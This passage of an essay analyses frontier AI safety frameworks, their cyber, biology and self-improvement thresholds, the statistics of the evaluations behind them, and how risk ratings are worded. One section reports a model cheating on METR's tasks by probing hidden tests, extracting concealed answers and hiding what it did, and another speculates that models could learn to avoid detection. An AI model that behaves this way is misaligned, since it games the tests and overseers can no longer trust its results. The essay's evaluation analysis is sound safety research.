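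A moving baseline is defensible because, if anyone can already download a model with some dangerous ability, a company that withholds the same ability protects almost nobody and deprives its users of something useful. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its 2025 policy. If a rival released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own addition to the risk would be small. It promised that it would then also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI has a marginal-risk clause too. Stelling and colleagues worry that companies that measure themselves against each other can all lower their standards together. A fixed baseline prevents that, but it sometimes restricts a model when the restriction achieves little.

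Benefits raise a similar problem because the cyber thresholds don't mention them. The ability to find unknown flaws is as useful for repairing software as for attacking it, but under OpenAI's wording it counts towards Critical whoever uses it. The company considers benefits later, when it decides who gets access, and that decision also affects who benefits. OpenAI gave Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. A security firm in that group can better protect its clients, while a small hospital outside it still faces whatever risk the model adds. Fischhoff's advice to assess risks and benefits together would make this trade-off explicit. Of the twelve frameworks, Meta's comes closest to this advice, in that Meta hopes publishing its approach will encourage work on quantifying both.

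### What counts as "meaningful" or "significant"

In the three companies' cyber thresholds, a lot can depend on one vague word. OpenAI's High level describes a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Its Critical level, which Astra reached, describes a model that acts with more autonomy against better-defended targets. Google DeepMind has a single level, for a model that gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

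OpenAI's High threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm likely to follow. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for instance if it can automate attacks but few criminals would use it. This is a substantive disagreement about what matters, but its size is unclear because Google DeepMind doesn't define "severe".

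Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In its 2025 policy, it described the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, but said the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, without resolving either question. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking abilities.

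In biology, the three companies' lower thresholds are more alike, as all concern helping people of modest skill or means to use known dangers. Anthropic's covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. But when Anthropic applied this wording to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

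Anthropic's upper threshold, for novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, caused more trouble. Anthropic conceded that, if the threshold is taken at face value, "many models already" give "significant help" to the expert-backed teams it describes. It called this a very literal reading that doesn't match the risks the policy is meant to address, concluded that Opus 4.7 was below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. The literal reading may well be unreasonable, but if "significant" means "significant enough to worry us", an outsider cannot use the threshold to predict Anthropic's verdict, because Anthropic still has to make, for each model, the value judgment that a threshold is supposed to settle in advance.

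Setting a threshold with a number is as much a choice as setting it with an adjective, but a number lets people see what the choice was and argue about it. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for putting numbers in their thresholds.

### Why twice the speed?

Thresholds for AI that automates AI research do contain numbers. Anthropic's threshold is met if the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic defines "twice the rate" as two years' normal progress in one year. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms would each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and twice the rate means an 81-fold gain. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research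 input may not make progress twice as fast.

Setting a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress expresses a view about how much lost time people can tolerate, since no particular disaster happens at that point. Anterola and colleagues explain that faster progress makes every other danger worse because defences have less time to catch up. A hospital system that needs two years to prepare for a new generation of attacks, for example, would get one. They add that nobody can yet model the routes to harm because nothing like this has happened before. Anthropic also worries that the acceleration could feed on itself. These are reasons to set a threshold somewhere, but they don't explain why it should be two times the earlier rate rather than one and a half or three.

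One of OpenAI's thresholds instead requires a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". The extra progress each rule allows depends on duration as well as speed. If a normal year's progress is one unit, a year at double speed produces two units, one more than normal. Three months at five times the speed produce 1.25 units instead of 0.25, which is also one more than normal. So the two rules allow the same extra progress if "several months" means three, and OpenAI's allows twice as much if it means six.

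The rules can still give different results for an actual model, depending on whether they require progress at two or five times the normal speed. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum of five times the normal speed for at least three months, and apply it to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. On a combined index of benchmark scores, Mythos Preview reached 161, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 between two Claude models from 2024 and early 2025, so it is above two but well below five. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview crossed Anthropic's own threshold, because the comparison covers 134 days rather than a year, the benchmark rate relies on just two models, and the calculation doesn't establish how much AI contributed to the faster progress.

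Another, less visible choice is which period sets the normal rate. The period needs to be fixed, such as 2024 or 2018 to 2024, because if a company kept updating it, a steady acceleration would keep raising the standard and might never cross the threshold. A company must also choose whether to act before it can measure an acceleration. If it waits, it will detect the acceleration late, because the measurement reflects work by earlier models. Anthropic's words "or expect" allow it to act sooner, at the risk of more false alarms.

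### What crossing the line obliges

A threshold has little effect if nothing follows from crossing it. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its framework requires, including a programme for vetted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview's higher score triggered no requirements. A company can still take precautions it never promised, but outsiders can't hold it to them.

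Promises also vary in firmness. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards, although it doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company free to do almost anything. (Anthropic's version 3.0 moved away from its earlier promise to pause on its own.)

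None of the twelve companies scores above 10% for stating in numbers how well its safeguards must work. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as an example, that attempts to trick a model into harmful answers should succeed less than 1% of the time. OpenAI had said what ability would require strong safeguards but not what counted as strong, so there was no pass mark for Astra's refusal rate.

OpenAI has since added steps around the threshold. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, and says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. These steps are more demanding than a single threshold, but OpenAI still judges at each stage whether the protections are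 "sufficient".

SB 53 adds little pressure to set strict thresholds. It requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

Companies can also change their thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of the document dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. That is a good reason to revise the wording, but OpenAI will choose the new wording knowing how its models perform. An earlier case at xAI looks worse. The company's draft framework contained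 specific capability thresholds, its Grok 4 model exceeded the cyber ones in July 2025, and the final framework, published the following month, left them out. The sequence doesn't prove a motive. A public explanation of each change would make it easier to tell whether a company had learned something or was weakening its commitments, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies have sometimes weakened commitments without giving one.

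### From a threshold to a dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues try to replace vague wording with an estimate of expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They do this with and without AI, and subtract:

**added harm = (attempts × success probability × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)**

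In their worked example, existing attackers carry on as before and AI brings additional attempts. The subtraction then leaves only the harm from the additional attempts. Three of the ten types of attack, for a model as capable as Mythos Preview that anyone can use, look like this:

| Type of attack | Attempts per year without AI | Additional attempts | Success rate of additional attempts | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
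|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7.2 million |

The 60% comes from Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 simulated attacks. All ten types together add $67.9 billion a year. To bring that down to $1 billion, the figure taken from SB 53, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective use of the model to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what it would be with public access. For a $500 million limit, the developer would have to cut it to about 0.74%.

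These percentages are less precise than they look, because almost every input is a guess. Anterola and colleagues call the inputs "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting assumptions. The main outside figure is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted exposure would be about 7% if the true cost were $100 billion and about 0.7% if it were $1 trillion. They chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion. For the ransomware row, they also estimated the success rate by multiplying the chances of each step in an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They flag this sevenfold gap as unresolved.

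The bigger problem is that the total depends little on the capability. About 73% comes from low-skill crime such as phishing, commodity malware and business email fraud. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, about fifty times the limit. The disasters that cyber thresholds describe contribute almost nothing, because the calculation assumes that AI barely helps with them. If these numbers are roughly right, OpenAI's list of catastrophic scenarios leaves out most of the expected damage, and Meta was right to include fraud. But the numbers could easily be wrong, and the dominance of low-skill crime was a modelling choice.

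The calculation also ignores AI's help to defenders. Anterola and colleagues test this by assuming that defensive AI cancels 75% of the low-skill harm, which still leaves $30.7 billion. Their firmest conclusion is that the harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion annual limit. Even with the lowest estimate of global cybercrime, the added harm is $13.6 billion. The conclusion would be wrong only if their other assumptions overstated the harm by a factor of about fourteen, or if defenders gained a great deal from the same models. Their estimate for access limited to vetted users is $0.32 billion, well below the limit, but it relies on exclusion rates that nobody has measured.

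Then there is the limit itself. SB 53's $1 billion refers to damage from a single incident, while $67.9 billion is a total for a whole year. Nearly two million additional successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each add up to $19.2 billion without any one of them coming near the legal line. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as an order-of-magnitude reference. But the 1.5% depends directly on it. An extra $1 billion a year is 0.2% of their estimate of existing cybercrime, and someone who thinks society should accept a 2% increase in exchange for widely available AI would get a permitted exposure of about 15%. No amount of data on phishing would say which of them is right. (The paper separately proposes a trigger for cyber safeguards that doesn't depend on the dollar figures.)

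### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

These difficulties strengthen the case for setting thresholds on capabilities. A company can test today whether a model breaks into a hardened browser, but it can't test how many people will try to misuse the model next year, how often they will succeed or how much damage they will do. The Frontier Model Forum made this argument on behalf of developers, and the cyber calculation supports it even though there is plenty of data on cybercrime.

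Risk is much harder to estimate in biology, where Anterola and colleagues found that they couldn't produce a defensible number. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero. Nobody has observed a complete attack of the relevant kind, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can estimate each quantity, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against. A company that waited for a reliable risk estimate before adding biological safeguards might not add them until after the first attack.

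Capability thresholds are a sensible way to decide when to act, but they are less good at showing that the resulting risk is acceptable. Whoever chose the capability thought it would make some harm too likely, which implies a judgment about probability even if none is stated. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, where outsiders can hardly examine it. Testing capabilities also has limits. Anthropic could run as many biology tests as it liked and still not know whether the help they revealed was "significant".

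Anterola and colleagues follow a proposal by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung to use risk estimates to decide where capability thresholds should go, while leaving release decisions to a fuller assessment. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for approving a release, but it can still show that a threshold is off by a factor of a thousand. Even for this limited use, a developer would have to write down which harm it wants to prevent and what probability of that harm it would accept.

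## What judgments lie between a test score and a safety verdict?

Even when a developer has written a threshold clearly, testers still have to decide how many attempts the model gets, how long it may work on each one and what counts as a success. Then somebody has to decide what a failure proves. Any of these decisions can change the verdict on the same model.

### A rule that one success can trigger

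The Last Ones is AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

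In July, Anterola and colleagues proposed using this simulation as a common trigger for stronger safeguards. A developer would run it a preset number of times, allowing each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). It would then calculate a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the lower end were above zero, the developer would have to act. For 2 successes in 10, the exact 95% interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

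Anterola and colleagues chose the lower end of the interval so that the verdict wouldn't turn on one lucky run. It doesn't have that effect. After a single success in n attempts, the lower end is

**1 − 0.975^(1/n)**

which comes to 0.25% for 10 attempts and 0.0025% for 1,000. More attempts make it smaller but never zero, since a model that has finished once can't have a success rate of zero. After no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. So the rule amounts to "act if the model ever finishes", and the confidence interval adds nothing to it.

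How strict this is depends on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of p gets through n attempts without ever finishing with probability (1 − p)^n:

| True success rate | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A model that completes the task 5% of the time will probably pass a 10-attempt test, in which any success counts as a failure of the test, and will almost certainly fail a 100-attempt one. Fixing the number of attempts in advance is useful because it prevents a developer from stopping before the model's first success. But committing to 5 attempts satisfies that rule as fully as committing to 50.

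Anterola and colleagues preferred a yes-or-no rule to a limit such as 5% because somebody would have to defend the 5%. But whoever chooses the number of attempts in effect sets a limit too, probably without noticing. A model with a true success rate of 6.7% has an even chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts, and a model with a rate of 1.4% has an even chance in 50.

The right number depends partly on which attackers we are worried about. A 5% success rate is plenty for a criminal gang that doesn't care which company it hits, because 20 independent attempts would give it a 64% chance of at least one success. The same rate is much less useful to a spy who has only one target and may alert the defenders by failing.

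A safety trigger could also require more than one success. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two independent attempts, to exclude lucky one-offs. Under this rule, a model with a 5% success rate would not set off the trigger in 91% of 10-attempt tests, compared with 60% if one success were enough. McFadyen and colleagues were comparing generations of models, where a fluke only distorts a trend. In a safety test, a single success might be the only warning, so their rule may be too lax for a safeguard.

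### What zero successes show

Before Mythos Preview, no model had finished the simulation. Anterola and colleagues list success rates below 5% for three of these earlier models, each of which had finished it in 0 of 10 or 0 of 15 attempts. The data don't support that, because the exact 95% interval extends to 31% for 0 out of 10 and to 22% for 0 out of 15. The interval would fall below 5% only after 72 attempts without a success.

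The evidence is even weaker at the budget named in the proposed rule. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million, and GPT-5.3-Codex ten and five. Five failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 52%. The models' actual rates were probably much lower, because both completed only about 11 of the 32 steps on average. But that inference depends on how far the models got, while the "below 5%" in the table looks like a measurement of how often they finished.

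The success counts also differ between sources:

| Source | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | not reported |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card, April 2026 | not named | 1 of 10 |
| AISI, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Anterola and colleagues, July 2026 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The May figures come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which explains that the figure for Mythos Preview changed because AISI had received a newer version of the model. It gives no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's count. Anterola and colleagues cite the system card for their figure of 2 out of 10, but OpenAI reported 1 out of 10 there, so the 2 may be a mistake.

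These differences don't change the outcome under the proposed rule, because every count in the table would trigger it. But if the rule required two successes, GPT-5.5 would pass on OpenAI's figure and fail on both of the others. The differences also don't show that GPT-5.5 improved between April and May. The interval is 0.3% to 45% for 1 success out of 10 and 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10, so one unchanged model could easily have produced both results.

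### How long the model may try

A model may fail because it ran out of tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and expected it to do better with a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which is why their rule fixes the budget. A model with no successes at 100 million tokens might finish the attack at a billion.

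McFadyen and colleagues tested how common this is. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was too weak to get further and the newer version of Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps. On a set of 71 shorter hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Larger budgets don't always help much, however. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points on a software engineering test.

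A low score on a small budget may reflect the budget more than the model's ability, and this problem is probably growing, since newer models tend to make better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets. They point out that the high end shows what well-funded attackers could do and the low end shows what people with little money could do. A developer that reports scores for only one budget has in effect chosen which of these attackers its safety verdict covers.

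AISI uses different token budgets for different purposes. To track progress over time, it estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, allowing only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but without the limit, the best models succeed so often that it couldn't calculate the figure. The small budget is sensible for comparing this year's models with last year's, but anyone who used the resulting figure to clear a model would be relying on a test that AISI deliberately made too hard to show the model's full ability.

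Other features of the simulation make it too easy. There are no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets". It therefore takes another judgment to decide whether finishing The Last Ones is good evidence of reaching High, and more attempts wouldn't settle the question.

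### What counts as a pass

Testers can also get very different scores from the same attempts. On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% when averaged across single attempts, and 90.5% when a task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in five attempts.

OpenAI used both approaches in its card for GPT-5.5. For its own simulated networks, it ran each scenario 16 times and recorded a pass if any run succeeded. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 scenarios, or 93%. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time would pass such a scenario 56% of the time, so the result shows what GPT-5.5 can do at its best but gives little information about its reliability. For a test with known types of flaws in web applications, OpenAI instead averaged single-attempt scores over three runs. It explained that these flaws are relatively easy to find and that consistency affects an attacker's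 costs and ability to avoid detection.

Both choices are reasonable. Counting the best of 16 is cautious if the concern is misuse, but it would be lax in a test of a safeguard, where even one failure in 16 matters. A reader who sees 93% and 66.7% in the same document can't compare them without knowing the scoring rules.

### Three answers for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the headline result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on a scoring decision. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The measurement uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

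GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer. METR worked out the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
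|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest figure is similar to the one for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from Anthropic. The highest is nearly seven working weeks, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. The interval in the middle row extends to more than five working years because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks.

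The best way to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An exam board is right to give no marks to a student caught with a crib sheet, but the zero is not an estimate of how much the student knows. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone deciding whether to give the model real work. It makes less sense for someone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overstate the model's ability, since finding the answer to a research problem in a hidden file shows no research ability, though it does show some skill at gaining unauthorized access.

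METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion was probably correct, as nothing METR reported suggests that the model was far ahead of its rivals. But the trend is weak evidence, because a threshold is meant to catch models that depart from the trend. AISI had found in May that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its trend for hacking.

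METR also had to interpret the model's misbehaviour, which included cheating and hiding what it had done. It found the incidents somewhat reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch worse behaviour, because the company had detected and reported them, though one could easily take them as a bad sign. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. There is a good argument for each step, but together they make it difficult to say what observation would count against a model. METR says outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell whether its monitoring works, which a test before release can't give them.

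OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### "No significant difference" and "possible uplift"

The judgments so far concerned tests of a model on its own, but measuring uplift requires people. In biology, the best evidence comes from a trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless stand-in. The AI group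 had the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. "No significant difference" accurately describes this result, and on this measure alone, the AI group did slightly worse.

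However, the trial had only nine successes in total, so it was unlikely to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They estimate that, at the success rate observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had truly doubled a novice's odds of success.

They therefore also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave an estimated uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that the uplift was above 1 was 85.5%. "Possible uplift" describes this result accurately. The AI group also did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

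The main outcome is more trustworthy in one respect, because Hong and colleagues chose the combined analysis only after they knew that few people had finished. A researcher who can choose among many analyses can usually find one that shows an effect. But the combined analysis uses far more of the data, and several versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar results. The AI models seem to have given novices a small amount of help, or possibly none, and a very large effect seems unlikely.

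How much help is too much is a separate judgment. The statistical model estimates an uplift of 1.32 times for the three core tasks. Applied to the internet group's 6.6% success rate, that would mean 87 successes among 1,000 novices instead of 66. OpenAI's threshold refers to "meaningful" uplift, and whether 21 more people per thousand is meaningful depends on what they could make and how many people would try.

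Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer systems make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, which more practised users might have done. But the trial simplified some tasks and supplied the laboratory and materials, so it may overstate what novices in both groups could do alone.

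The trial also offers a good example of changing a standard fairly. After the sessions ended, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little of a starting material. They made the change before learning which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour one conclusion, which is the usual concern when a pass mark changes after the data are in.

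### Showing danger or ruling it out

People will read the biology trial as a reason to release the model or to keep the safeguards on, depending on whether they think danger must be shown before anyone restricts a model or ruled out before anyone releases it.

The difference can be stated exactly. Take a limit, such as a 5% success rate, and the 95% interval from a test. If danger has to be shown, the developer restricts the model only when the whole interval is above the limit. If danger has to be ruled out, the developer restricts it unless the whole interval is below the limit. The limits in this table are only examples, and the last test of the network attack is imaginary:

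| Result | 95% interval | Limit | If danger must be shown | If danger must be ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack, 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 5% | release | restrict |
| Network attack, 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 5% | release | restrict |
| Network attack, 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 5% | restrict | restrict |
| Network attack, 0 of 100 | 0% to 3.6% | 5% | release | release |
| Biology trial, typical task | 0.74 to 2.62 times | 2 times | release | restrict |

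When a test score's uncertainty interval includes the safety limit, the verdict depends on whether danger must be proved or ruled out. This will happen often, since small tests produce wide intervals. People who think a false clearance is far worse than a false alarm will want danger ruled out.

Ruling out danger takes a lot of testing, however. To show with 95% confidence that a model completes the network attack less than 1% of the time, a tester would need 368 attempts without a success, or up to 36.8 billion tokens at the full budget, and the result would apply only to that network and budget. A developer that insisted on ruling out every danger to this standard would restrict almost everything, including models nobody has reason to fear. A developer that waits for danger to be shown may restrict too little, because it can clear a model by running a small test.

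Developers don't always put the burden of proof in the same place. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had spent days looking for flaws in real, hardened software but had not produced a complete working attack. It called this "evidence against classifying it as Critical". In August it took precautions with Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. The April verdict was reasonable in itself, because OpenAI had run a demanding test and could identify the model's weakness, which was judging which leads were worth pursuing. Still, the model's failure to build an attack in one series of tests doesn't prove that it was unable to build one.

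For AI self-improvement, OpenAI made the stronger claim that its tests could rule out the High level, which it equates with a capable mid-career research engineer. The original card made this claim about GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model, but a later version on OpenAI's website names GPT-5.5, so the old name was probably left over from an earlier document. The claim rests on four sets of tests, including one in which no model solved more than 5.8% of problems that had each delayed an OpenAI team for at least a day. This is decent evidence that the model couldn't do an engineer's whole job, if one accepts that hard debugging problems are a fair stand-in for the job, though many mid-career engineers might not solve them either.

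Anthropic's verdict on Claude Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had already declined to take the phrase "significant help" in that threshold literally when it assessed Opus 4.7.

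The two statements about Mythos 5 can both be true. A model could speed up a state laboratory's work on a known pathogen and still be of little use for inventing something worse than COVID-19. The uplift could also be significant but less than Anthropic considers enough, an amount that outsiders still can't work out. But "not crossed" could mean either that Anthropic had good evidence that the model was below the threshold, or that it lacked good evidence that the model was above it. A government deciding whether to prepare for new weapons would want to know which was meant, because the two offer very different reassurance.

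### When a reviewer rejects the argument

The burden of proof was also at issue when METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was a "very low" risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. That is a more ambitious claim than saying the model is below a capability threshold, and a company that makes it takes on the burden of ruling out danger.

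In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers, who had also seen unpublished material from Anthropic, concluded that they did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". METR also criticised the staff survey that Anthropic used in its case. People who use a model every day often notice things that benchmarks miss, but colleagues can share the same blind spots, and employees have a stake in what their company concludes. A survey is therefore better at identifying a possible risk than at ruling one out.

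How much METR's review matters depends on a value judgment about whether danger has to be proved or ruled out. Rejecting the argument for "very low" risk doesn't show that the risk is high, so someone who wants proof of danger could read the review and change nothing. But someone who wants danger ruled out would have to conclude that Anthropic hadn't yet done it.

Anthropic responded by revising the text. On 8 May, METR published two versions of its review, the original and one updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It expected those changes to match the ones discussed in the updated review in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised another update if any differences affected its opinion. METR recommends reading the original version, which assesses the report as Anthropic first submitted it. This is useful advice, because a reader who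 saw only a corrected report might not realise that Anthropic had reached its verdict before making the corrections.

A reviewer would hope to see an argument revised after criticism, but revision becomes a problem if the conclusion was fixed all along and only the reasons for it could change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi makes a complaint of this sort about the next report, from August 2026. He writes that in several places Anthropic essentially concedes his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review of that report but had not requested one.

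## How does wording change what readers take from a safety result?

Most people learn about a safety result from one or two sentences in a news story. A developer can usually describe the same result in several accurate ways that leave different impressions. In OpenAI's test, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and didn't refuse the other 8.5%. A hospital administrator who hears only the second figure will probably worry more than one who hears only the first.

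Framing is a choice of words, comparison or emphasis that changes what readers conclude from the same facts. The best-known experiment on it is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the first. Another group of 155 read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme, and only 22% chose it.

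People who respond to framing may be less irrational than they seem. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and that the framing effect vanished when the question made clear that the numbers were exact. Readers assume that writers choose their words for a reason, so they are likely to draw conclusions when a company changes an adjective in a risk rating.

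### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rated "overall alignment risk as very low". Alignment risk is the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Two months later, the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the next model in the Opus line, rated the risk "low". Readers who compare the two cards will naturally conclude that the newer model is more dangerous.

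That conclusion requires both labels to be points on one scale for the same risk, and they almost certainly are. There is some room for doubt because the September card refers to "catastrophic harm from misalignment" rather than "overall alignment risk", and Anthropic also uses "low" for other dangers. In the Opus 5 card, it calls the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". But both alignment ratings are part of Anthropic's assessment of catastrophic risks under its safety framework, and a third document connects them. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company wrote that it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm "as low rather than very low".

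The July and September ratings may not have quite the same scope. Anthropic reached the July rating by comparing Opus 5 with an earlier model, Fable 5. The September ratings refer back to the company's August risk report, and such reports cover all of its models at the time.

The 1 September card also shows that the rating changed three weeks before Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic's stated reason was "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The change is therefore no reason to think Opus 5.5 is worse than Opus 5. Anthropic would presumably have rated Opus 5 "low" too if it had released that model in September.

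Raising a risk rating because of uncertainty is sensible. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its models are as well behaved as they seem. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if they are and 1 in 100 if they aren't, which makes the overall chance about 1 in 5,000. If incidents then reduce the company's confidence to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 900, even though no model has changed.

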